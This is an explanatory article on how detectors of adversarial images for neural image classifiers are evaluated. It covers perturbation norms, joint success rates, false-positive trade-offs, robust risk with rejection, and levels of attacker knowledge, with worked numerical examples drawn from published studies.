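# How adversarial example detectors are evaluated: attacker knowledge, success criteria and detection metrics

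## What an adversarial example detector does

An adversarial example detector is a program that runs alongside an image classifier and rejects images that someone seems to have altered to make the classifier err. It computes a score for each image and rejects those that score too high. It does not repair the image or work out the right label. Researchers test a detector by attacking it and counting how many of the altered images it catches. The result depends heavily on how the attack works and what is counted, and published figures have often overstated detectors' performance. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten recently proposed detectors and found a way past all of them.

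### Classifiers and the images that fool them

An image classifier is a function, f, that takes an image as a list of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed set. The classifiers in this literature are neural networks. The network computes a number, called a logit, for each possible label, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and returns the most probable label. Anyone with a copy of the network can also calculate, for each pixel, whether a slight increase in brightness would raise or lower a given logit. These directions make up the gradient, which most attacks use to decide how to change the image.

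This research often uses three image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger pictures, which one widely used network processes at 299 by 299 pixels. MNIST is the easiest, and a defence that works there may give no protection on the other two.

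An adversarial example is an image that a classifier gets wrong even though it is very close to one the classifier gets right. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a label of their choosing, and made a set of images that looked unchanged but were all labelled "ostrich" by AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. Random noise has much less effect. When they added enough of it to MNIST digits to make them hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%, while calculated changes about a sixteenth that size reduced it to zero.

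*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why this is possible. If a linear function has n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, moving every input by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε × m × n. The change to each input stays small, but the shift in the output grows with the number of inputs, and an image has thousands. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work.

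An attacker may want the classifier f to make any mistake or a particular one. Write x for the original image, y for its correct label and x′ for the altered image. An untargeted attack succeeds with any nearby x′ for which f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label t, so that f(x′) = t. Targeted attacks are harder because they need larger changes, and they succeed less often, according to the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021). The gap can be wide when there are a thousand labels, since many of them are similar (two breeds of dog, for example) and an untargeted attack only has to reach the nearest one.

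### Norms and the perturbation budget

"Close" needs a measure. Call the change δ = x′ − x, with one entry for each pixel value. Two measures do most of the work:

L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

L-infinity norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. If the 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image run from 0 to 1, shifting every value by 0.01 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 0.55. Shifting a single value by 0.55 instead gives practically the same L2 norm, but the L-infinity norm is 55 times as large, and the picture has a coloured dot in it. A third measure, L0, counts the altered pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use all three in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but concede that none matches human eyesight exactly.

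The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make in the chosen norm, so ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. A value of ε can be interpreted only with its norm and pixel scale. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity change of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the scale from 0 to 1.

A success rate is also meaningless without a budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label. Some attacks have no fixed budget and look for the smallest change that works. It is natural to report the size of that change for these attacks, because, as *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) observes, the success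 rate of an unbounded attack should always be 100%.

### From correct labels to rejection

The obvious defence is a classifier that labels altered images correctly, so that f(x′) = y for every x′ within the budget. Early attempts did poorly. One of them, defensive distillation, trains a second network on the softened probabilities of the first, and it appeared to cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner published three new attacks that each succeeded against it on 100% of the images they tried. Adversarial training, which shows the network altered images with their correct labels during training, held up better but reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. Under their strongest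 attack, with the budget of 8 just described, it labelled 45.8% correctly.

Detecting adversarial examples seemed easier than classifying them correctly, because a detector only has to decide whether an image has been tampered with, not what it shows, and the classifier can often stay unchanged. Carlini and Wagner's study of detectors describes how researchers who could not classify adversarial examples correctly tried to detect them instead. This approach assumed that altered images differ from natural ones in some way the attacker cannot remove, and the study's experiments are strong evidence against that assumption. Rejection also helps only where the system can go without an answer. A bank can pass a rejected cheque to a clerk, but a self-driving car at speed has no one available to check a rejected image.

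### Score, threshold and counts

Let g(x) be the detector score of an image, with higher values meaning that the image is more likely to be adversarial, and let τ be the threshold. The whole system then works like this:

- if g(x) ≤ τ, it outputs the label f(x);
- if g(x) > τ, it rejects the image.

The three possible outputs are the right label, a wrong label and a rejection. The detector is meant to reject altered images, and rejecting an unaltered one is a false alarm. The attacker wants a wrong label on an altered image. The right label on an altered image does no harm, so it is hard to decide how to count it.

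Feinman and colleagues proposed a detector that runs the classifier many times on the same image, each time with a random selection of the network's units switched off. Its score, g(x), is the amount by which the outputs vary. Switching off units should leave the label of a natural image unchanged but may change the label of an adversarial one. Carlini and Wagner re-ran the detector on MNIST with 30 repetitions and τ = 0.02. It caught 96% of the adversarial images from two simple attacks and flagged fewer than 1% of the natural images. Some other detectors treat low scores as suspicious, and negating those scores makes them follow the same convention.

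Two rates of this kind describe any detector at a given threshold. Suppose that someone runs a detector on 1,000 unaltered images and 500 adversarial ones, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Adversarial images | 400 | 100 | 500 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unaltered images that the detector flags, here 50/1,000 = 5%. The detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of adversarial images that it flags, here 400/500 = 80%. The false-negative rate is the share of adversarial images that it misses, which equals one minus the detection rate, here 100/500 = 20%.

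Neither rate is very informative on its own, because both depend on the threshold. With a higher threshold, the same detector might flag only 10 of the unaltered images and 250 of the adversarial ones, giving an FPR of 1% and a detection rate of 50%. A detector that flagged every image would have a detection rate of 100%, but its FPR would be 100% too. The table also omits the label that the classifier gave each image, so it doesn't show how many of the 100 missed images were misclassified.

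### Weak attacks and strong ones

Five attacks account for most of the published tests, and they differ enormously in strength.

The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is a weak attack that takes one step, moving every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the classifier's error. JSMA (the Jacobian-based saliency map attack) is also weak. It changes a few pixels by a large amount, picking them greedily by their estimated effect on the target label. Projected gradient descent takes many small gradient steps and returns the image to within the allowed perturbation after each one. It is strong when its settings are chosen well. The Carlini-Wagner attack, also strong, searches for the smallest change that produces the target label. AutoAttack is a strong standard test that runs a fixed set of four attacks, two of them improved versions of projected gradient descent,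 and needs no tuning.

The weak attacks worked for their original purposes. JSMA reached its target 97% of the time while altering about 4% of the input features, according to *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), the paper that introduced it. But it searches over pairs of pixels, which takes some 2³⁶ operations per step on an ImageNet picture, so Carlini and Wagner recorded it as failing there. The fast gradient sign method was meant to demonstrate the linearity argument, and Carlini stresses that it was never meant to test robustness. On ImageNet, with a randomly chosen target label and no limit on the size of the change, it succeeded 2% of the time, while the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded every time. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 56.1% accuracy against the single-step fast gradient sign method and 45.8% against twenty steps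 of projected gradient descent, so about ten points of its apparent robustness came from the choice of attack.

Strong attacks can fail too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of projected gradient descent to its fixed step size and to the usual error function, whose gradient can vanish when the network is very confident. They built AutoAttack in response and ran it on more than 50 published classifiers. Accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and more than ten points lower for 13 models. AutoAttack remains a popular benchmark, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) gives as a reason for using it.

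### A strong attack and an adaptive attack

None of these attacks, as published, accounts for a detector. An attack's strength is how well it finds images that fool f. This is separate from whether the attack is adaptive, meaning designed against the particular defence under test, though the two are easily confused.

The difference is plain in the mathematics. The L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack solves

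minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′)

where ℓ(x′) falls as the logit of the target label overtakes the others, and the constant c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. The detector score g appears nowhere. If the detector flags the result, it has caught an attacker who was not hiding. An adaptive attack puts the detector into the problem:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · (ℓ(x′) + h(x′)), with h(x′) = max(g(x′) − m, 0)

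The new term h is a penalty that disappears once the score has fallen to m, a value the attacker picks at or below the threshold. Carlini and Wagner used a similar formula against a detector that measures how typical an image is of its class, and they set m so that the altered image had to look more typical than half of the training images. An image found this way will pass the detector, but it may be somewhat further from the original than before because the search must now meet two conditions.

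Carlini uses a cipher to explain why this is needed. Suppose the only known code shifts each letter by 13 places, and everyone can break it by shifting back. Changing the shift to 14 places would defeat every existing attack but add no security, because the attacker would just shift back by 14. Similarly, a detector that catches all the published attacks may add no security against an attacker who adapts to it.

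An adaptive attack can still be too weak to test a defence properly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. They concluded that such attacks cannot be automated and need careful fitting to each defence. AutoAttack, which appeared within weeks of their paper, needs no fitting, but Croce and Hein propose it only as a minimal test. Failing it is enough to reject a defence, but a detector that passes must still be tested against an attacker who has read its description.

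### Three choices in every evaluation

To evaluate a detector, the evaluator must define a successful attack. Under the strict definition, called joint success, the classifier must mislabel an image and the detector must fail to flag it. Looser criteria are based only on the detector's decision. The evaluator must also decide what the attacker knows, which can range from nothing about the detector (zero knowledge), through its type and training method (limited knowledge), to every parameter (perfect knowledge). The result can be summarised as the detection rate at a stated false-positive rate or as the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate across all thresholds.

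## What counts as a successful attack on a detector

An attack achieves joint success when it beats the classifier and the detector together. For an altered image x′ with correct label y, this means that

f(x′) ≠ y and g(x′) ≤ τ

For a targeted attack, the condition on the label becomes f(x′) = t.

An attack succeeds on an image only if the classifier mislabels the image and the detector accepts it. Suppose an attack on 1,000 images gives 500 of them a wrong label and a high detector score, so the detector rejects them, and gives the other 500 the right label and a low score. The attack has fooled the classifier half the time and passed the detector half the time, but the system has not output any wrong labels. If both had happened on the same 500 images, those two rates would be unchanged, but joint success would be 50% instead of 0%.

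Adaptive attacks often evade the detector without fooling the classifier, because the search can push the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still returns the right label. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses part of its perturbation budget to evade a detector that the image already evades. Fooling the classifier and evading the detector can also conflict directly. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, took 1,000 images on which projected gradient descent had fooled a classifier, and compared the direction that raises the classifier's error with the direction that lowers one component of their detector's score. The directions opposed each other on 99.8% of the images, with a median cosine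 of −0.76, where −1 would mean exactly opposite.

### The rates behind joint success

Yun and colleagues define three rates, all on images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack:

- the misclassification rate is the share of these images that get a wrong label after the attack;
- the conditional evasion rate is the share of the misclassified images that the detector misses;
- the joint success rate is the share of all the images that get a wrong label and also pass the detector.

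It follows that

joint success rate = misclassification rate × conditional evasion rate

System robust accuracy is one minus the joint success rate. It is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly or the detector flags.

The detection rate is harder to interpret because it depends on which images the evaluator calls adversarial. If the evaluator keeps only images that fooled the classifier, the detection rate is one minus the conditional evasion rate. If the evaluator keeps every image the attacker altered, the rate also includes failed attacks and no longer has a fixed relation to joint success.

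### Three attacks on the same thousand images

Take 1,000 images that a classifier labels correctly, and three invented attacks on the same classifier and detector at the same threshold.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that fool the classifier | 990 | 300 | 900 |
| Of those, flagged | 940 | 30 | 90 |
| Of those, passed | 50 | 270 | 810 |
| Misclassification rate | 99% | 30% | 90% |
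| Conditional evasion rate | 5.1% | 90% | 90% |
| Joint success rate | 5% | 27% | 81% |

Attack A behaves like a strong attack that ignores the detector. Attack B behaves like an adaptive attack that puts too much weight on lowering the detector's score. Attack C strikes a good balance between fooling the classifier and lowering the score.

An evaluator who ran only attacks A and B could truthfully report that the detector catches 95% of adversarial images and that an adaptive attack fools the classifier only 30% of the time. The detection rate comes from A and the misclassification rate from B. A reader who combines them will conclude that about 30% × 5% = 1.5% of attacks get through, which is true of neither attack. B gets through on 27% of the images. The reader would also have no reason to suspect that an attack like C might exist, because each figure seems to show that one half of the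 defence holds. Reporting joint success separately for each attack prevents this.

Failed attacks can also distort a detection rate. Attack B left 700 of its 1,000 images with their correct label. If the detector flagged all 700, its detection rate over all altered images would be 730/1,000 = 73%. If it flagged none of them, the rate would be 30/1,000 = 3%. Joint success is 27% in both cases, and the harm is the same. Counting flagged failures as detections can therefore make a detector look strong when it misses nine of every ten misclassified images. Counting unflagged failures as misses can make a detector look weaker than it is.

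Even C's 81% may underestimate the danger. An attacker with copies of the classifier and detector can run all three attacks on an image, check the results and send whichever one works, so the evaluation should report the share of images on which at least one attack succeeds. That share is at least 81% here, and it could be 100% if A or B succeeded on each of the 190 images where C failed.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, measured how much the error rises when the worst result is taken for each image instead of from a single attack. Their method, CCAT, trains a network to have low confidence on altered images, so that low-confidence inputs can be rejected. They tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, using seven attacks with 84 random restarts in total, and kept the wrong answer with the highest confidence for each image.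 The best single attack produced an error of 23.6%, while the worst case per image across all attacks was 39.1%. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, which could also reject images, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. CCAT's lead was therefore 28.5 points when measured by the best single attack, but 16.9 points when measured by the worst case per image. Different restarts succeeded against CCAT on different images, so no single run showed how many images were vulnerable.

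### Joint success at a stated false-positive rate

Joint success, like the detection rate, needs to be reported with a false-positive rate. Bryniarski and colleagues, who re-measured four published detectors, use a metric called SR@N, the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the detector's false-positive rate is N%. They give the example of an SR@5 of 94%, which could mean that 94% of the images get the target label and the detector flags none of them, or that all the images get the target label and the detector flags 6%. In both cases, and in any mixture of the two, the system outputs the attacker's label for 94% of the images.

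They report SR@5 because many earlier papers used a false-positive rate of 5%, and SR@50 as an extreme that would halve the model's accuracy. A larger N makes the attack harder because the detector flags more inputs, both clean and adversarial. They also choose each target label at random from the incorrect labels. Since untargeted attacks are easier, a high SR@N implies that untargeted attacks would also succeed, but a low SR@N does not rule out their success.

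Yun and colleagues measured system robust accuracy at ten false-positive rates. Their detector adds two scores together. One rises when small auxiliary networks fail to reconstruct the classifier's intermediate layers from its last layer, and the other when slight learned transformations of the image change the output by an unusual amount. They attacked it on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 by running projected gradient descent on

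minimise −L(x′, y) + λ · g(x′)

where L is the classifier's error and λ sets how much the attack cares about the detector. The table gives the average system robust accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

| False-positive rate | λ = 1.00 | λ = 0.50 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.7 | 22.6 | 23.4 |
| 10% | 26.0 | 30.5 | 32.9 |
| 15% | 32.1 | 38.0 | 40.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 44.8 | 48.0 |
| 25% | 44.5 | 51.2 | 54.3 |
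| 30% | 50.2 | 56.4 | 59.4 |
| 35% | 55.2 | 61.2 | 63.9 |
| 40% | 60.1 | 65.4 | 68.0 |
| 45% | 64.5 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| 50% | 68.5 | 73.0 | 74.8 |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, joint success is between 77% and 79%. With the same budget and false-positive rate, the same detector looked nearly perfect against SimBA, an attack that queries only the classifier and does not use the detector. System robust accuracy was then 97.6%. Under a third attack, which Bryniarski and colleagues designed to avoid perturbation waste, it was 33.7%. The result can therefore change by more than 70 points with the choice of attack, even when the metric, budget and threshold rule stay fixed.

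Accuracy is lowest at λ = 1.00 in every row, but the gap at 5% is too small to mean much because results there varied between runs with a standard deviation of eight points. Each column covers one attack setting. An attacker who tried all three settings on every image and kept any success would do at least as well as the best single setting.

Yun and colleagues then replaced the classifier with an adversarially trained one and obtained 93.3% to 93.6% at a false-positive rate of 5%. They leave stronger attacks that account for the detector, and better use of restarts, to future work. Restarts exposed many of CCAT's errors, so until someone has tried both, 93% is better read as an upper limit on the system's robustness than as an estimate of it.

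### Errors on unaltered images

A detector can raise its system robust accuracy simply by rejecting more images. If it rejected every image, its system robust accuracy would be 100%, but it would be useless. In the bottom row of the table, accuracy under attack rises to between 68.5% and 74.8%, but the detector rejects half of all unaltered images.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a definition that closes the loophole. Let F(x) be the output of the whole system, with the symbol ⊥ standing for a rejection. The robust risk with detection at budget ε is

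R(F) = the expected value, over images x with labels y, of max 1{ F(x) ≠ y or F(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

where the maximum runs over every x′ within distance ε of x, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if it does not. An image counts as a failure if the system rejects or mislabels it unaltered, or if any version within the budget gets a wrong label and passes. The system may reject altered versions freely, but it must label the original correctly. A detector that rejects everything now has a risk of 100%. Tramèr needed a definition without this loophole to prove his theorem, which relates the difficulty of detecting adversarial examples to the difficulty of classifying them.

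Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 unaltered images, and the detector wrongly rejects 40 of the 950 that the classifier labels correctly. The attacker finds altered versions that the detector accepts and the classifier mislabels for 455 of the remaining 910 images, and for 20 of the 40 whose originals the detector rejected. Joint success, measured on the 950 correctly labelled images, is 475/950 = 50%. The robust risk with detection is (50 + 40 + 455)/1,000 = 54.5%. The 20 images do not add to the risk because they already counted as failures when the detector rejected the originals.

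The difference grows with the false-positive rate. If a detector rejects half of all unaltered images, the robust risk with detection is at least 50%, so the system is robust on at most half the images by this definition. The figures of 68.5% to 74.8% in the bottom row would fall to 50% or less.

No one can try every x′ within the budget on a neural network. An attack finds some of the failures and may miss others, so the risk it measures is a lower bound on the true risk.

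Stutz and colleagues use a similar measure that handles rejection differently. Their system accepts an image when the classifier's confidence, meaning its highest class probability, is at least a threshold. The thresholded robust error is a fraction:

- the numerator is the number of test images for which some version within the budget is both accepted and mislabelled;
- the denominator is the number of test images for which some version within the budget is accepted.

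If the system accepts every input, this is the ordinary robust error. The original image is within the budget, so it counts as an error if the system accepts and mislabels it, even without an attack.

The denominator of thresholded robust error leaves out images that the system rejects in every version. Suppose a system always rejects 500 of 1,000 images, and the attacker finds an accepted error on 100 of the others. Its thresholded robust error is 100/500 = 20%, but its robust risk with detection is at least 600/1,000 = 60%. Without a limit on rejections, the measure would be easy to abuse. Stutz and colleagues keep the gap between the two measures small by setting the threshold so that the system rejects at most 1% of the unaltered images that the classifier gets right.

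Their terms can mislead anyone comparing papers. They call unaltered images the positives, so their "99% true positive rate" is a 1% false-positive rate in the usual terminology for detectors, and their "false positive rate" is a rate at which adversarial images get through. For an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, they report a "false positive rate" of 47.6% and a thresholded robust error of 62.7%. The "false positive rate" leaves out mistakes on unaltered images, and this network mislabelled 15.5% of the unaltered images it accepted.

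### Rejecting a harmless change

Every measure so far counts rejecting an altered image as a good result, however slight the alteration. This suits a system that should stop at any sign of tampering, but it suits a self-driving car less well. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, give the example of a slightly altered speed-limit sign that the car could have read correctly. If the detector rejects the image, a person may have to take over.

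Their solution is to penalize rejection for small changes but not for large ones. They pick a fraction α between 0 and 1. Within distance αε of the original, the system must give the correct label, and a rejection is an error. Between αε and the full budget ε, it may either give the correct label or reject. They then plot the error for every α. At α = 0 the error is Tramèr's robust risk with detection, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary robust error, which allows no rejection.

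The total robust loss reduces the curve to a single number. A wrong label has a loss of 1. A rejection at distance r from the original has a loss that the evaluator chooses, such as 1 − r/ε, which falls linearly from 1 for an unaltered image to 0 at the edge of the budget. The attacker picks the outcome with the highest loss for each image. If the rejection loss is 1 − r/ε, the total robust loss is the area under the error curve.

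Chen and colleagues tested CCAT on MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1. It rejected only 1.82% of unaltered digits, and its robust accuracy by Tramèr's definition was 75.5%. But for 99.3% of the test digits, it rejected some version that differed from the original by no more than 0.02. That is a twentieth of the budget, so CCAT's robust accuracy at α = 0.05 is at most 0.7%. Almost all of the 75.5% depends on not counting rejections of tiny changes as errors.

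The training method helps explain this. CCAT trains the network to lower its confidence steeply as the change to the image grows. With the settings that Stutz and colleagues used on MNIST, the training target for a change of 0.02 gives the correct digit a probability of only about 55%. Low confidence close to the original image is therefore intended, and whether it is a defect depends on how much harm a rejection does.

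Chen and colleagues analyse a detector that rejects every image within distance δε of the classifier's decision boundary, the surface where its label changes. For two classes, they prove that the detector's error at α is no higher than the ordinary robust error of the original classifier at a budget of (α + δ)ε or (1 − δ)ε, whichever is larger. With δ = 0.25 and α = 0.25, that budget is 0.75ε. With the same δ and α = 0.9, it is 1.15ε, which gives a worse guarantee than having no detector. They also show that no detector can beat this bound in the worst case.

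### An attacker who wants rejections

Some attackers only need the detector to reject an image, not a wrong label. Rejections can be enough to stop a car, block a rival's uploads or overwhelm human reviewers with alarms. Joint success and SR@N count every rejection this attacker causes as a win for the defence. The ordinary false-positive rate doesn't measure this attack either, because it is computed on unmodified images. The relevant measure is the share of normally accepted images that the attacker can get rejected within the budget. For CCAT on MNIST, that share is close to 99% with changes of at most 0.02, although its false-positive rate is below 2%. At every α above 0, the error curve of Chen and colleagues counts such a rejection against the defence if the altered image is within distance αε of the original. The total robust loss adds a penalty for these rejections, which the evaluator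 chooses.

An attacker might also cause false alarms without altering anyone else's images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) considers this for stateful detectors, which look for similarity across a series of queries because attackers who cannot see inside a classifier often have to send it thousands of similar images. An attacker could set off such a detector by sending many similar but harmless images. Lee and colleagues simulated this with noisy copies of one image, and also tested successive stills from a fixed camera. Blacklight, an earlier detector that compares fragments of each query with stored fragments of past ones, flagged every sequence of highly similar images. Lee and colleagues' own detector also checks whether the classifier's probabilities drift over time, as they do during an attack, and flagged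 none of the harmless sequences.

### Evasion that spoils the attack

An attacker can sometimes get past a detector only by changing the image so much that the attack no longer counts as a success. Lee and colleagues report that, against their detector, an attacker who adds enough random variation to make the queries look unrelated fails to produce a successful adversarial example. The attacker has failed if the final image exceeds the distortion budget or the classifier labels it correctly, but the budget must be fixed in advance. Otherwise, an evaluator could dismiss any successful attack by calling the noise "too visible" after seeing the result. Evasion also doesn't always require a large distortion. Lee and colleagues got past Blacklight with a small one, by changing one pixel in each of the fragments that it compares.

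When an attack relies on many queries, success has to be defined for the whole series, because the attacker needs only one image that fools the model at the end. A detector that flags most queries but reacts after the attacker has finished has not prevented the attack. Lee and colleagues report that their detector identified attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. That is early for attacks that need tens of thousands of queries, though an attacker with many accounts could continue after losing one.

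In a patch attack, the attacker replaces a small region of the picture with a pattern, such as a printed sticker on a road sign, and may change the pixels in that region by any amount. Suppose that a detector looks for regions with an unusually strong influence on the classifier, and that the attacker weakens the pattern until the detector no longer flags it. If the classifier then reads the sign correctly, the attack has failed under joint success, which requires fooling both the classifier and the detector, even though a count based only on the detector would include it as a miss. The evaluator should still search for a pattern that fools both, because a better patch might succeed where the weakened one failed.

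### Detectors that judge a batch

Joint success assumes one decision per image, but some detectors judge whole batches. USAD (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of unaltered ones. It measures how widely the classifier's internal features spread and how they respond to random noise, and flags the batch if the difference from the reference set is too large to attribute to chance. The false-positive rate is then the share of unaltered batches that it flags, which Zhou and colleagues set at 5%. The detection rate becomes the test's power, which is how often it flags batches that contain adversarial images.

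Power grows with batch size. Zhou and colleagues ran an adaptive attack designed to raise the classifier's error while shrinking the measured difference, with a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. USAD flagged 81.8% of batches of ten adversarial images and 99.8% of batches of twenty. With batches of ten, the part of the test that measures spread, used alone, flagged 100% under an ordinary attack and 18.6% under the adaptive one.

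These batches contained only adversarial images, which a careful attacker would avoid. Zhou and colleagues also tested batches of 50 that mixed unaltered images with adversarial images from an ordinary attack. USAD flagged 90% of batches with 20 adversarial images, but only 35% of those with ten. The other 65% passed, along with every adversarial image in them. If all ten images fool the classifier, joint success per image is 65%, even though the attacker made no attempt to evade the detector.

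A flagged batch also contains unaltered images. If the system rejected the whole batch, an attacker who mixed 20 adversarial images with 30 from other users would get those 30 rejected nine times out of ten. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a flag to trigger other defences or human inspection instead, so the outcome for each image depends on that next stage. To compare such a system with a detector that judges single images, an evaluator would have to run the next stage too and count how many wrong labels the system returns and how many unaltered images it rejects.

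## What the attacker is assumed to know

An attacker who wants a low detector score must know that a detector exists and have some way to predict how it will score an image. The table lists what the attacker has at each of the three levels of knowledge.

| What the attacker knows | Zero knowledge | Limited knowledge | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | Everything | Everything | Everything |
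| That a detector exists | No | Yes | Yes |
| The type of detector and how it was trained | No | Yes | Yes |
| The detector's parameters, including its threshold | No | No | Yes |
| The detector's exact training data | No | No | Yes |

The attacker has full access to the classifier at every level of attacker knowledge because the test should measure what the detector adds. If the evaluator hid the classifier too, an attack might fail for reasons unrelated to the detector.

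A zero-knowledge attacker runs an ordinary attack on the classifier and submits the result. A perfect-knowledge attacker can calculate the detector score g(x′) and its gradient, so it can run an adaptive attack directly. A limited-knowledge attacker has no access to g, so it must build a substitute for g to run an adaptive attack.

### Where the levels come from

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first appeared in 2013) defined two levels of attacker knowledge, perfect and limited. In one of its test cases, software labels PDF files as harmless or malicious. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows which features the software extracts from a file, what type of classifier it uses and the trained classifier. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the features and the type, but has neither the trained classifier nor its training data. The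 paper had little need for a zero-knowledge level, and didn't include one, because the classifier was itself the defence and anyone trying to evade it already knew that it existed.

Once researchers began adding detectors to existing classifiers, it became realistic to assume that an attacker did not know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner tested all three levels of knowledge in their study of ten detectors. In an early version, they called the attackers oblivious, white-box and black-box. In the final version, they use the names in the table and credit the levels to Biggio and colleagues, whose 2013 paper contains only two of them. The zero-knowledge level, where the attacker does not know about the detector, seems to be Carlini and Wagner's own addition.

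Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) came close to the same idea that year in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* They tested Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, in five scenarios. In two, the attacker uses no knowledge of Drebin and either submits the malware unchanged or scrambles its code with a commercial tool. In the other three, the attacker knows progressively more: first the features and some similar data, then the learning algorithm as well, and finally the trained classifier.

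### Different attackers under one name

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) use "zero knowledge" for an attacker who can only query a classifier and read its answers. This attacker may still know that there is a defence. Biggio and Roli also doubt that an attacker's knowledge is ever literally zero, because someone who knows that a network classifies animals also knows that it learned from pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels.

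The definition of "limited knowledge" varies even more. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) calls the intermediate level "graybox" and assumes the attacker knows everything except the parameters, while other definitions withhold more information.

| Source and term | The attacker knows | The attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Meng, graybox | The defence's structure, training procedure and training set | Its parameters |
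| Carlini and Wagner, limited knowledge | The type of detector and how it was trained | Its parameters and exact training data |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues, limited knowledge | The type of detector and the features it uses | Its architecture and training data |
| Biggio and Roli, limited knowledge with surrogate learners | The features | The type of learning algorithm, the parameters and the training data |

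A detector that withstands Meng's graybox attacker has passed a harder test than one that withstands the attacker in the bottom row, though a paper could describe either as robust to an attacker with limited knowledge. The term "black-box" is even more ambiguous. It means limited knowledge in the early version of Carlini and Wagner's study and query access in Biggio and Roli's review. Meng defines a black-box attacker as one who doesn't know the defence's parameters, which is also true of his graybox attacker, but in his black-box experiments the attacker ignored the defence altogether. Readers therefore have to check what the attacker in each experiment actually used.

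### What a test at each level can establish

Let s₀, s_L and s_P be the highest joint success rates that any attacker could achieve with zero, limited and perfect knowledge, within the same perturbation budget. An attacker can always ignore information, so knowing more cannot reduce the best achievable result:

s₀ ≤ s_L ≤ s_P

If a zero-knowledge attack achieves joint success on 60% of images, all three rates are at least 60%, and the evaluator can reject the detector without further tests. If the attack achieves 2%, the other two rates could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. Carlini and Wagner therefore treat the zero-knowledge test as one that any detector should pass easily.

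They consider a limited-knowledge test informative only when the zero-knowledge attack has failed and the perfect-knowledge attack has succeeded. If the zero-knowledge attack succeeded, a limited-knowledge attacker could use it too. If even a perfect-knowledge attacker can't evade the detector, an attacker with less information can't either. In the remaining case, hiding the parameters may protect the system, and the test measures how much.

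This logic holds for the best possible attacks, but an evaluator only has the results of particular attacks, and one that uses less knowledge can do better than one that uses more. For example, attacks on defensive distillation that followed the distilled network's own gradients mostly failed, because the training had made those gradients hard to use. Meng recounts that one way around this was to build the adversarial images on an easier network and then submit them to the distilled one, which doesn't require knowing the distilled network's parameters. A limited-knowledge attack is therefore worth trying even after a perfect-knowledge attack has failed, because if it does better, the perfect-knowledge attack was too weak.

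### Surrogates and transfer

A limited-knowledge attacker has no access to the detector, so they build their own copy, called a surrogate, and attack that instead. This works because an adversarial image that fools one network often fools another trained for the same task, even if the two were trained on different data. This property is called transfer.

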